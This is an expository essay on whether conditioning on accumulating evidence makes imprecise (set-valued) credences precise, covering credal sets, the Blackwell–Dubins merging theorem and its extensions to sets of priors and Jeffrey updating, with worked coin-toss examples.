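# Does accumulating evidence make imprecise credences precise?

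## Sets of probabilities and what it means for them to shrink

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In Bayesian epistemology, the standard mathematical theory of rational belief, an agent has an exact credence in every proposition it can consider. These credences all come from one probability function p, which assigns 1 to whatever must be true and assigns "A or B" the sum of the probabilities of A and B when they can't both be true. An agent that learns E changes its credence in any hypothesis H to the conditional probability of H given E, which is p(H and E) divided by p(E). A credence that is a single number from one such function is called sharp, or precise.

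Theories of imprecise probability represent a degree of belief with a range of numbers instead of a single number. In *Imprecise Probabilities*, a handbook chapter, Mahtani contrasts the top card of a shuffled pack with snow in London on New Year's Day 2026, which was still years away when the chapter appeared. Anyone can work out that the probability of the card being a red picture card is 6/52, but there is no such calculation for the snow. A sensible person could still think snow that day unlikely, far from impossible, and much likelier than snow at midsummer. Mahtani suggests ranges for this state of mind, say 0.1 to 0.4 for New Year's Day and 0.01 to 0.05 for Midsummer's Day. The worry behind such ranges goes back at least to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued that no practical judgment could put a number on the probability of every argument, according to the historical appendix in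 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

### Why one number can be too many

The main reason for imprecision is that evidence is often too limited to justify any particular number. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, illustrates this with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The agent knows that the first urn holds fifty black and fifty white marbles, and that the second holds only black and white marbles, in an unknown ratio. It knows nothing about the colours in the third. Vallinder asks how confident the agent should be, for each urn, that a random draw will be black.

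For the fifty-fifty urn the answer is 0.5. For the urn with the unknown ratio, many people would also answer 0.5, by the principle of indifference, under which you spread credence equally over possibilities that you have no reason to rank. For the urn of unknown colours, that principle yields 1/2 if the possibilities are divided into black and not black, but 1/11 if they are divided by the eleven basic colour terms of English, and the evidence favours neither division. The philosopher James Joyce, whose position Vallinder sets out and then attacks, objects to the demand for a number. On his view, any exact credence about the two obscure urns amounts to acting on evidence that the agent does not have. *Should you go with your best guess?* makes a similar complaint about questions where there are plenty of considerations but they pull in different directions, and nothing in the information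 favours one way of weighing them.

Defenders of sharp credences reply that their theory does record how much evidence lies behind a credence, in the conditional probabilities. Someone who has watched a coin land heads in 50 of 100 tosses and someone who has never seen it tossed may both have a credence of 0.5 in heads, but one more toss will hardly change the first person's credence and may change the second's a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) grants this but answers that the sharp theory still cannot make sense of preferring to bet on the well-tested coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

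Not knowing the chances does not always call for imprecise credences. It depends on which probability functions the evidence rules out. In an example Vallinder takes from Joyce, an urn contains coins of unknown bias, but for every coin with a given chance of heads there is another with the same chance of tails. A coin picked at random could have any bias, yet the symmetry makes 0.5 the right credence in heads.

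### Credal sets and how they learn

An agent with imprecise credences represents its uncertainty by a set of probability functions, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. Whatever holds for every function in the set holds for the agent. For example, if every function gives snow at New Year a higher probability than snow at midsummer, the agent considers snow at New Year more likely. Where the functions differ, there is no further fact about what the agent thinks, so the set is not a list of guesses at a hidden true credence. The agent also assigns no weights to the functions. If it did, it could average them into a single function, and its credences would be precise.

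The smallest probability that members of the set give an event is its lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. (Strictly, these are the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound, since a set may approach a value without reaching it.) The width of the interval is the difference between them. If a ticket pays 1 dollar when the event happens and nothing otherwise, the lower probability is the highest price at which the agent would buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which the agent would sell it. At prices in between, the agent may do neither. The formal appendix in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a few conditions on which gambles an agent accepts to derive lower probabilities, and then derives credal sets from those.

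Summarizing a set of probabilities with intervals loses information. In a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. These two intervals omit the fact that the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3 in every member of the set, so a member that gives blue a higher probability gives yellow a lower one.

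An agent with a credal set C normally updates by conditioning each probability function in it on the evidence E, so that C becomes { p(· | E) : p in C }. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version of the rule drops any function that gave E probability zero, because the conditional probability is then undefined. Every other function stays, and one that gave E a very low probability has the same standing as one that gave it a high probability. So these functions can narrow the set only by moving closer together.

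For example, suppose a coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, called its bias, and the credal set contains two priors (probability functions from before any tosses). Each prior spreads its probability over the possible biases by a Beta distribution, whose density at bias x is proportional to x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1), where α and β determine its shape. One prior uses Beta(1,1), which is flat, and the other uses Beta(8,2), which strongly favours heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is the average bias, α/(α+β), which is 0.5 for the flat prior and 0.8 for the Beta(8,2) prior.

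Now the coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses. Conditioning a Beta prior adds the observed heads to α and the observed tails to β, so after y heads in n tosses the probability of heads becomes (α+y)/(α+β+n). That probability is now 61/102, or 0.598, under the flat prior and 68/110, or 0.618, under the leaning prior, so the interval has shrunk from a width of 0.3 to 0.02.

α and β can be read as counts of heads and tails already seen. The leaning prior starts with the equivalent of ten tosses, and a hundred real tosses easily outweigh them. Beta(8000,2000) also starts at 0.8, but it starts with the equivalent of 10,000 tosses, so the same data would only move it to 0.798. How fast a credal set narrows therefore depends heavily on how much data its priors are equivalent to. Some sets never narrow at all, which is called belief inertia, and some evidence makes an interval wider, which is called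 dilation.

### Four things that "shrinking" can mean

The drop from 0.3 to 0.02 concerns one event, heads on the next toss. This narrowing of the interval for the next observation is the most familiar sense in which a credal set shrinks.

An agent may care more about a hidden quantity, one it never observes directly, such as the coin's bias. Before the tosses, the flat prior gives a probability of 0.40 that the bias is greater than 0.6, and the leaning prior gives 0.93. After the tosses, the probabilities are about 0.49 and 0.66. The interval has narrowed, but it is still 0.17 wide, more than eight times as wide as the one for the next toss. The two functions now nearly agree on whether the bias is greater than 0.5, with probabilities of about 0.98 and 0.99. So how far the set has shrunk depends on the question, even for one hidden quantity. This is because the data have centred both distributions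 close to 0.6, where a small difference between their centres considerably changes the probability that the bias is above 0.6 but hardly changes the probability that it is above 0.5.

A stricter test looks at all events together, using a distance that Cohen and Hutter (2020) define in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The k-step variation distance between two probability functions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event about the next k observations. It never decreases as k grows, because every event about the next five tosses is also an event about the next ten. Its limit, as k goes to infinity, is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two functions over all events, however far ahead. For a whole credal set, the natural measure is the largest total variation distance between any two members. If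 it goes to zero, the members end up giving similar probabilities to every measurable future event, which is the strong kind of agreement that *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes for two agents who start from different priors.

For the coin, both distances are easy to compute. An endless run of tosses would reveal the bias, so the total variation distance over the whole future equals the distance between the two distributions over the bias.

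| Tosses seen | Heads | Next toss, from Beta(1,1) | Next toss, from Beta(8,2) | Difference on next toss | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.583 | 0.700 | 0.117 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.598 | 0.618 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.002 | 0.06 |

Both columns fall, but the difference on the next toss falls faster. Once the data outweigh the priors, ten times as many tosses divide it by about ten and divide the total variation distance by only about three. After a hundred tosses, the two functions nearly agree about the next toss but still differ by 17 percentage points on some events involving the long run of tosses.

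The last sense of shrinking is practical. A credal set is effectively sharp for a decision if it is narrow enough that the same action is best under every member. Consider again the ticket that pays 1 dollar on heads, with the interval now running from 0.598 to 0.618. If the ticket costs 50 cents, the expected gain is 9.8 cents at 0.598 and 11.8 cents at 0.618. Buying is best under every member, so the agent can act as if it had a single number. If the ticket costs 60 cents, it loses 0.2 cents on average at 0.598 and gains 1.8 cents at 0.618, so the members no longer all favor the same action. The agent's beliefs are the same in both cases, but the 60-cent price falls inside the interval and the 50-cent price falls outside it.

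A disagreement of a cent or two matters little for one ticket, but it grows with the stake. Whichever way the agent chooses, the choice's expected shortfall against the alternative, under any probability in the set, is at most the width of the interval times the stake. For a million tickets at 60 cents, the same interval runs from an expected loss of about 2,000 dollars to an expected gain of about 18,000.

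With more than two options the pattern is the same. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, considers six gambles on a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. Three of them are each best for some probability in that range. One pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads, and is best if the probability of heads is below 2/5. Another pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails, and is best above 2/3. The third is a hedge that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and is best between those thresholds. If the agent with the two Beta priors faces these gambles, the flat prior favours the hedge and the leaning prior favours the bet on heads, both at the start and after ten tosses. After a hundred tosses both favour the hedge, so the set is effectively sharp for this decision, though its members still assign different probabilities to heads.

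A decision rule that always produces an answer does not make a set of probabilities effectively sharp, because it leaves the disagreement among the set's members unchanged. Γ-maximin, for example, selects the option with the best worst-case expected value, and Troffaes notes that it usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. In his example, it selects a gamble that pays 2.35 whatever happens, although that gamble does not have the highest expected value under any member of the set.

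### The question

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the credences of an agent with a credal set are often precise enough, given the available actions, for the agent to behave more or less like a strict Bayesian. How far can we rely on accumulating evidence to bring this about? *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) raises a similar problem for communities, asking how scientists could reach objective conclusions if their inferences depend on the priors they start with. A credal set raises this problem within a single agent, because its members can disagree just as scientists with different priors do. We therefore need to know when conditioning on more evidence brings the members closer together, when it leaves them as far apart as before, and when it drives them further apart, and in which of the four senses.

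AI systems raise the question in an extreme form, since they learn from more data than any person could read in a lifetime. The question also bears on how cautious AI designs would behave. Cohen and Hutter define an idealised agent that keeps its most probable models of the environment, enough to cover a fixed share of its belief, and picks the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also defer to a mentor, who may be human. How much this caution constrains the agent depends on how much the models it keeps still disagree about the policies open to it. If an AI system started with a credal set and conditioned every member on vast amounts of data, would its credences become effectively precise on the questions that matter for its decisions?

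## The Blackwell–Dubins theorem: when two priors come to agree

The simplest imprecise credal set has two members, so the simplest version of the question is whether two probability functions come to agree when an agent conditions both on the same data. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins answered it in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes their result as "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data," though the condition in parentheses is much harder to meet than it sounds.

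### What the theorem states

Two agents watch the same infinite series of observations. Before it starts, one has the probability function P over all possible infinite series, and the other has Q. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In other words, the agent with P doesn't rule out anything that the agent with Q considers possible.

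After n observations, both agents condition on what they have seen. Let d(n) be the total variation distance between their updated functions over the whole future. The theorem is then:

If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d(n) goes to zero as n grows, with Q-probability 1.

The last phrase means that the set of series on which d(n) fails to go to zero has probability zero under Q. That set may have a high probability under P. Suppose Q belongs to someone certain that a coin lands heads with probability 0.51, and P to someone who gives equal weight to 0.50 and 0.51. The first person is certain that they will come to agree, but the second thinks there is a 50% chance that they never will. For both to be certain of agreement, absolute continuity has to hold in both directions, so that P and Q give probability zero to exactly the same events.

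The theorem also assumes countable additivity, meaning that if no two events in an infinite sequence can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Stewart and Nielsen note in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence* that this assumption is contentious as a norm of rationality but that the mathematics requires it. They also discuss how the result extends from pairs of priors to certain larger sets.

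### Why it holds

The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* tracks the ratio Z(n), which is the probability of the first n observations under Q divided by their probability under P.

1. Absolute continuity guarantees that there is also a ratio for the whole infinite series, the density Z of Q relative to P. Weighting P by Z produces Q. Without absolute continuity no such weighting exists, because no weight can turn a probability of zero into a positive one.
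2. Z(n) is the expected value of Z under P, given the first n observations. This makes it a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. By a theorem of Joseph Doob, it settles down, and its limit here is Z. Under Q, the limit is positive with probability 1.
3. After n observations, the density of the updated Q relative to the updated P is Z/Z(n). Since Z(n) approaches Z, this ratio tends to 1, and two functions whose density ratio is 1 are the same function. More exactly, d(n) is the expected value of |Z − Z(n)| under the updated P, divided by 2Z(n). The numerator goes to zero and the denominator settles at a positive number.

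The two Beta priors from the earlier coin example show this happening, with the flat prior Beta(1,1) as P and the leaning prior Beta(8,2) as Q. Z then depends only on the long-run frequency of heads, x, and equals 72x⁷(1−x), which is about 0.81 if x is 0.6. Z(n) starts at 1. It is 1.02 after 6 heads in 10 tosses, 0.84 after 60 in 100, and 0.81 after 600 in 1,000. After that, more tosses at the same frequency would barely change how much the data favour one prior over the other.

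The distance need not fall at every step. In an example from QuantEcon, P gives five outcomes a probability of 0.2 each, while Q gives them 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance is 0.2. The agents first learn whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. This raises the expected distance to 0.23 under Q and 0.30 under P. The distance falls to zero when they learn the outcome.

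### Agreement is not truth

A separate theorem about convergence to the truth needs only one probability function, P. It covers any hypothesis about the whole series, such as that the long-run frequency of heads is above 0.6. With P-probability 1, the agent's credence in the hypothesis goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false. Merging compares two agents with each other, and they could agree and both be wrong.

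For example, suppose a coin has a bias of 0.6, but two agents consider only the values 0.5 and 0.8, with different starting weights. Their probability functions give probability zero to the same events, so each agent is certain that they will merge, and they do, because both become certain of 0.5. As QuantEcon explains, an agent whose models are all wrong ends up with the one closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how fast the data count against a model. A credal set with these two members would become precise but settle on the wrong bias. Agents can also agree about all future data while disagreeing about a hidden state behind the data.

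Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, also read the theorem as a result about accuracy. If the process Q that generates the data is absolutely continuous with respect to the agent's prior P, the agent's forecasts eventually become accurate for every event.

This requirement is strong, even for a coin. Suppose the true bias is exactly 0.65 and the agent has a flat prior. The true probability that the long-run frequency is exactly 0.65 is 1, but the flat prior gives this probability zero, as it does for every exact value. QuantEcon shows that the total variation distance between the agent's forecasts and the truth therefore stays at 1 forever. The forecast for the next toss still converges to 0.65. Two agents with different Beta priors also merge with each other on this coin, but proving it requires a different theorem (Bernstein–von Mises), since both priors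 give probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly 0.65.

### Two coins that never merge

Suppose one person is certain that a coin's bias is 0.50 and another is certain that it is 0.51. Both give every finite sequence of tosses a positive probability, so no finite number of tosses could refute either of them. Their forecasts for the next toss differ by only 0.01. Yet they never merge, because each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible. The total variation distance between their forecasts for the whole infinite future starts at 1 and is still 1 after a billion tosses.

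Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, turn such a disagreement into a series of bets. For these two coins, the person who believes in 0.50 pays $99 on heads and receives $101 on tails. Each side expects to gain a dollar per toss and, by the law of large numbers, is certain of averaging that gain in the long run, but they can't both be right. Miller and Sanchirico prove the theorem this way. If two agents keep disagreeing by some minimum amount, they can keep making bets that both expect to win, and they end up with opposite certainties about who wins in the long run, which absolute continuity rules out.

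They argue that absolute continuity looks harmless because people picture a finite set of possibilities. With finitely many possibilities, an agent who gives each the same probability rules nothing out. Over infinite sequences of coin tosses, the equivalent agent is certain that the coin is fair, and so gives probability zero to every long-run frequency except one half.

Two agents can fail to merge even when their forecasts for the next toss converge. Suppose one agent considers every toss fair, while another gives heads on toss m a probability of 0.5 + 0.1/√m. By toss 10,000 their forecasts differ by 0.001, and the difference keeps shrinking, but the distance between their probabilities over the whole future stays at 1. With 0.1/m in place of 0.1/√m, they do merge. This follows from a theorem of Shizuo Kakutani, which QuantEcon presents. When the tosses are independent under both probability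 functions, as here, merging depends on whether the squared differences between the forecasts have a finite sum. They do for 0.1/m but not for 0.1/√m.

### No rate

A learner who gives the biases 0.50 and 0.51 equal weight avoids the deadlock. Any event to which this learner gives probability zero also has probability zero under both coins, so the learner's forecasts merge with the true coin's probabilities, whichever coin that is.

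Convergence is slow, though. If the bias is 0.51, each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.51 by 1.02, and each tail multiplies them by 0.98. The logarithm of the odds rises on average by 0.51 × ln 1.02 + 0.49 × ln 0.98, or about 0.0002 per toss. Odds of 100 to 1 have a logarithm of about 4.6, which the expected logarithm reaches after roughly 23,000 tosses. Even then, there is about one chance in fifteen that the odds still favour the wrong coin. Separating 0.50 from 0.501 takes 2.3 million tosses, because a gap one tenth as large requires a hundred times as much data.

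The number of tosses needed also depends on the starting weights. If the learner initially gives 0.51 a weight of one in a million, the number rises from 23,000 to about 92,000. The theorem holds for any positive weight, however small. It therefore gives no rate of convergence, because no number of observations is enough for every pair of priors that satisfies its condition.

QuantEcon's simulations show slow merging with less extreme priors. They compare Beta(1,8), which makes heads unlikely, with Beta(8,1), which makes heads likely, on 80 coins drawn from the first prior. The average distance was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins that landed heads less than 0.4% of the time, to which the second prior gives almost no weight.

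### How often the condition holds

Stewart and Nielsen cite a 1994 proof by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer that two agents can't merge without absolute continuity, and Pomatto and colleagues prove a version for any P that gives every finite sequence a positive probability. To see why, suppose some event has probability zero under P but not under Q. If the event is true, Q's probability for it goes to 1 (with Q-probability 1) by convergence to the truth, while P's stays at zero, so the distance between them goes to 1.

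This applies to agreement about the whole future. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, study a weaker kind of merging that covers only predictions about the near future and can happen without absolute continuity. The agents whose forecasts differ by 0.1/√m are an example. For many decisions this weaker agreement would be enough.

But even weak merging is rare among arbitrary priors. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), Miller and Sanchirico draw two agents' priors over sequences of zeros and ones at random, under a very permissive definition of "random". Almost surely, the two priors have no chance of merging weakly, and each agent is certain of a set of sequences that the other considers impossible.

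Their earlier paper makes this less surprising. All possible histories can be pictured as a tree that branches at each observation. A prior gives a forecast at every branching point, and conditioning moves the agent to the next one. If someone fills in the forecasts at random, twice, there is no reason for the two sets to become more alike further along the tree.

Nobody picks priors at random, and the members of a credal set usually come from one family of models, as the Beta priors do, so the result doesn't show that such a set will fail to merge. It does show that conditioning alone doesn't produce the agreement, and that much of the agreement must already be present in the choice of family. Miller and Sanchirico make the same point about a common remedy, having all agents spread their credence over one countable list of possible histories. This guarantees absolute continuity, but only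 because the agents have already agreed on the list.

### Certain by whose lights?

Both theorems hold "with probability 1" according to the agent's own prior. Someone who is certain that a coin's bias is one third is also certain of converging to the truth about it, and is wrong if the bias is anything else. Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that this self-assurance counts against Bayesianism.

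Belot's main example is an agent who sees an infinite string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether it is periodic. No finite amount of data can settle this. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some further digits would raise the agent's credence in "periodic" to at least one half and others would lower it below one half. An adversary who chooses the digits can keep raising and lowering the credence in this way, so the agent never stops changing its mind.

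The strings that do this to an open-minded agent are also typical in a topological sense. For any number k, and after any data, some continuation forces at least k changes of mind. A set defined by a countable list of such conditions is "comeagre", which is the topological notion of containing nearly everything. Yet the agent must give this set probability zero. Belot objects that a Bayesian is not allowed to think there is even a small chance of failing at a task where failure is typical. Huttegger, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), notes that the same worry applies to merging.

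One reply to Belot criticizes his use of topology. Nielsen and Stewart recount in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* that Jessi Cisewski and colleagues took him to require that comeagre sets get positive probability, and objected that this has untenable consequences. For instance, an agent who considers a coin fair is certain that the frequency of heads will converge to one half, but the sequences on which it does so are topologically negligible, so the requirement would forbid anyone to consider a coin fair. Nielsen and Stewart agree that the requirement is too strong, but they think Belot needs only the weaker claim that modesty should sometimes be permissible. That seems the better reading, and if it is right, the reply does not defeat Belot's objection.

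Adam Elga replies by giving up countable additivity, which makes such modesty possible. Nielsen and Stewart extend his reply by showing that, for any assignment of probabilities to finite stretches of data, some finitely additive function agrees with it on all of them and gives every comeagre set probability 1. An agent could therefore forecast every finite stretch exactly as if the coin were fair and still be certain that the frequency of heads will not settle at one half. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) argues that credences of the kind Elga, Nielsen and Stewart propose are deceptive rather than modest. Giving up countable additivity also weakens merging, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem fails for some functions that are only finitely additive, as Pomatto and colleagues show.

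Huttegger keeps the standard theory but questions the role of infinity. In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), he argues that most of the worry goes away if convergence is about learning from a large but finite number of observations. His later paper makes this precise with a series of coin tosses whose length is greater than any ordinary number. An agent who considers the coin fair knows that their credence in "the last toss is heads" will still be 0.5 after any ordinary number of tosses, so they do not expect to approach the truth about it. The agent can therefore be modest about convergence where modesty makes sense, as it does here, while ordinary amounts of data are plausibly enough to learn the long-run frequency of heads.

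Imprecision offers another way out. Huttegger mentions Brian Weatherson's argument that agents with imprecise probabilities are not guaranteed to converge to the truth. Each member of a credal set assigns probability zero to its own failures to converge, but another member may assign those failures a positive probability.

Belot's hard cases matter little for most decisions, which depend on questions that a finite number of observations would answer. The dependence on the agent's own probabilities matters more, because neither theorem guarantees anything about a world to which the agent's prior gave probability zero. Vovk (2008), in *Merging of opinions in game-theoretic probability*, avoids this exception with merging results that hold for each individual sequence and for finite amounts of data, but these results cover only forecasts one step ahead.

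## When a whole set of priors converges

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem compares two probability functions, but most credal sets have infinitely many members. Even if every pair in a set merges, some pairs may take far longer than others, and the width of the agent's intervals at any time depends on the members that are furthest apart. For the whole set to converge, the largest distance between any two members has to go to zero.

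Schervish and Seidenfeld (1990), in *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence*, found conditions that guarantee this. They started from a 1954 result by Leonard Savage, in which finitely many investigators come to agree on which of several hypotheses is true. The investigators must agree beforehand on which hypotheses have probability zero and on how probable each hypothesis makes the data.

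### Sets with finitely many corners

A mixture of two probability functions P and Q is a weighted average wP + (1−w)Q, with w between 0 and 1. A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. An extreme point is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. The extreme points of a triangle are its three corners, while a disc has infinitely many, because every point on its rim is one. The convex hull of a set of functions is the smallest convex set that contains them. The convex hull of the two Beta priors from the coin example is the line segment between them.

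Schervish and Seidenfeld's result is then:

As evidence accumulates, the largest total variation distance between any two updated members of a credal set goes to zero, with probability 1 under every member, if the set meets two conditions. The first is that all its members give probability zero to the same events. The second is that the set is closed (it contains every function that its members approach) and convex, with finitely many extreme points.

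The proof uses the fact that conditioning a mixture of extreme points gives a mixture of the conditioned extreme points. If R = w₁P₁ + … + wₖPₖ, then R(A | E) is the average of the Pᵢ(A | E) with weights wᵢPᵢ(E)/R(E). The evidence shifts weight towards the functions that gave it a higher probability. For example, 60 heads in 100 tosses is 0.84 times as probable under the leaning prior, Beta(8,2), as under the flat prior. In an equal mixture of the two, the leaning prior's weight therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.46. The mixture's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.607, between the flat prior's 0.598 and the leaning prior's 0.618.

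Every updated member gives an event a probability between the smallest and the largest that the updated extreme points give it. Two members therefore can't disagree about the event more than some pair of extreme points does, so the largest distance in the set is always between two extreme points. A set with k extreme points has k(k−1)/2 pairs of them. Each pair merges by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, except on a collection of series with probability zero, and finitely many such collections together still have probability zero. Since the largest of finitely many distances goes to zero if each of them does, the whole set merges.

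Stewart and Nielsen point out that a set of priors also merges if it fits inside such a set with finitely many extreme points. For example, a disc inside a triangle merges, even though the disc has infinitely many extreme points.

As with two priors, the theorem guarantees convergence but sets no limit on how long it takes, and a single slow-to-change prior at a corner of the set can delay convergence for the whole set. If the agent adds Beta(8000,2000) to the two Beta priors, the theorem still applies. But after 60 heads in 100 tosses, the interval for heads on the next toss runs from 0.598 to 0.798, and at the same frequency of heads it takes about 90,000 tosses to narrow to a width of 0.02.

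An agent with such a set is as certain of reaching agreement as any sharp Bayesian. Weatherson's argument for doubting convergence doesn't apply here, since all the members of the set give probability zero to the same events. This certainty would not count against the agent by the standard in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues, 2018), where modesty means that rival opinions respond to new facts in a way that can resolve the disagreement between them.

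### Why pairwise merging is not enough

Merging is uniform if, for any tolerance, there is a point in the series after which every pair of members stays within that tolerance. If the members merge only pair by pair, each pair has its own such point, and there may be no single point that works for every pair.

For example, suppose an agent considers only the biases 0.50 and 0.51, and its credal set contains every prior that gives 0.51 a weight between 0.01 and 0.99. This set has two corners, so it merges uniformly. If the bias is 0.51, it takes about 46,000 tosses, on average, for the prior with the lowest weight on 0.51 to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favour of 0.51. If that lowest weight is one in a trillion instead, it takes about 161,000.

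Now let the set contain every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Any two members still merge. But however long the series, some members started with so little weight on 0.51 that they have hardly moved, while others started nearly certain of it, so the largest distance between members stays at 1. The theorem doesn't apply because this set is not closed. Closing it would add a person who is certain of 0.50 and a person who is certain of 0.51, who rule each other out. The best-known cases of belief inertia also come from sets with no limit on how stubborn a member can be.

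### Compact sets

Compactness is a weaker condition than having finitely many corners, since all sets with finitely many corners are compact and so are many sets with infinitely many. A closed set of probability functions is compact if, for any tolerance, we can pick finitely many members so that every member is within that tolerance of at least one of them. Stewart and Nielsen report that Schervish and Seidenfeld showed that compactness in total variation distance does not guarantee uniform merging with probability 1, although weaker kinds of merging still occur.

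A small example shows how it can fail. Let P be the function that gives rain a probability of 0.5 each day and, from day 2 on, gives an alarm on day m a probability of 1/m, with all these events independent. For each m, let Pₘ agree with P except that, if an alarm sounds on day m, Pₘ gives rain on the next day a probability of 0.9. The distance between Pₘ and P is 0.4/m, so the functions Pₘ converge to P, and together with P they form a compact set. They also give probability zero to the same events. Each pair merges completely, because two functions agree about everything once the days on which they differ have passed.

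The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the alarm almost surely sounds infinitely often. Every time it does, one member gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 while P gives it 0.5. The largest distance in the set therefore keeps returning to at least 0.4. Adding all the mixtures doesn't change this, because the members that assign 0.9 are still in the set.

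These disagreements do become rare. On day 1,000 the alarm has a probability of 0.001, and on a day without an alarm the whole set nearly agrees. Something similar holds for every compact set whose members give probability zero to the same events. The expected distance between two members after any amount of data, calculated using either one, is at most twice their initial distance, so a finite selection of members can approximate the rest. For any tolerance, there is therefore a single date by which any pair chosen in advance will very probably agree to within that tolerance. But the agent can't rule out that the data will later single out a pair that disagrees. The weaker guarantee, for pairs chosen in advance, may be enough for someone who has to act on one particular day, at least if few members matter for the decision.

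Schervish and Seidenfeld emphasize that how much agreement a compact set reaches also depends on what counts as "close". For example, if only the next ten tosses matter, a few coins with known biases between 0.4 and 0.6 are enough to approximate all the others in that range. But over the whole infinite future, any two coins with different biases are at distance 1, so no finite selection comes near the others.

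### Uncertain evidence

Conditioning assumes that the agent becomes certain of its evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that much of what people learn is less definite. In his best-known example, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana retell in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, someone sees a friend's coat by candlelight. The coat looks blue, so the observer becomes more confident, but not certain, that it is blue.

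Jeffrey's rule divides the possibilities into cells, here the colours the coat could have, and treats the experience as giving each cell Eᵢ a new probability q(Eᵢ). Probabilities conditional on each cell stay the same. The new probability of any event A is then the sum of q(Eᵢ) × p(A | Eᵢ) over the cells. If one cell gets probability 1, this is ordinary conditioning on that cell.

Caprio and Gong (2021), in *Dynamic Precise and Imprecise Probability Kinematics*, illustrate the rule with a hospital that plans three operations of a new kind and learns that another hospital had 80 successes in 100. If it treats its three operations as a random sample from those 100, the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 successes become 0.007, 0.094, 0.391 and 0.508. If it also thinks that the order of successes and failures makes no difference, the probability that the first operation succeeds is 0.8. Every prior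 that has this symmetry and initially gives each of the four counts a positive probability would lead to the same result, so a credal set of such priors would become precise in one step.

The priors agree so quickly because they all adopt the same new probabilities for the cells. Stewart and Nielsen need the same assumption to extend uniform merging to Jeffrey's rule for the kind of set that Schervish and Seidenfeld considered. Their proof builds on a theorem by Huttegger about pairs of priors and requires two further assumptions. First, the agent's present probability for a cell must equal the expected value of the agent's future probability for it. Second, for every ε there must be some δ such that any event with a prior probability below δ has a new probability below ε at every stage.

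The argument has to be made cell by cell, because Jeffrey's rule can turn a convex set into a non-convex one. Stewart and Nielsen's counterexample has two priors and two cells. After updating, an equal mixture of the priors has weight 4/9 on the first prior inside one cell and 4/7 inside the other, so it no longer lies on the line between the two updated functions. But the corner argument still works within any single cell. A Jeffrey update is an average of these within-cell probabilities, weighted by the new probabilities of the cells, and the last assumption prevents those new probabilities from concentrating on cells where the members still disagree.

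That assumption also explains why the set may settle on a probability such as 0.8. Ordinary conditioning on endless coin tosses gives the observed sequence probability 1, however improbable it was beforehand, and so drives every hypothesis about the sequence to 0 or 1. Conditioning of this kind breaks the assumption, so the extension complements the original theorem and does not contain it. A Jeffrey learner who satisfies the assumption has to leave probability spread over many possible sequences, so a hypothesis that is true on some of them and false on others can keep an intermediate probability. All members of the set approach the same limit, which Brian Skyrms calls a maximally informed opinion. In Stewart and Nielsen's example, an event's probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 at the start and ends at 0.8, so the agent has a definite probability for the event but still doesn't know whether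 it occurs.

Jeffrey's rule doesn't specify how to get the new probabilities for the cells. Caprio and Gong set each member's new probability for a cell to β times its old one plus (1−β) times the observed frequency. The agent chooses β between 0 and 1 and may vary it with the amount of data. Because the observed frequency is the same for every member, the update multiplies the width of a cell's interval by β. If β is 0.1, an interval from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.08 wide.

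The speed of narrowing therefore depends partly on the agent's choice of β, since a smaller β gives a narrower interval from the same data. The members of the set also keep their old conditional probabilities within each cell, so they still differ on whatever the cells don't distinguish. Caprio and Gong study when the updated sets contract and when they dilate. They also mention separate work on the limit of a long sequence of such updates, which yields a strong law of large numbers for these sets.

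### Imprecision as a starting point

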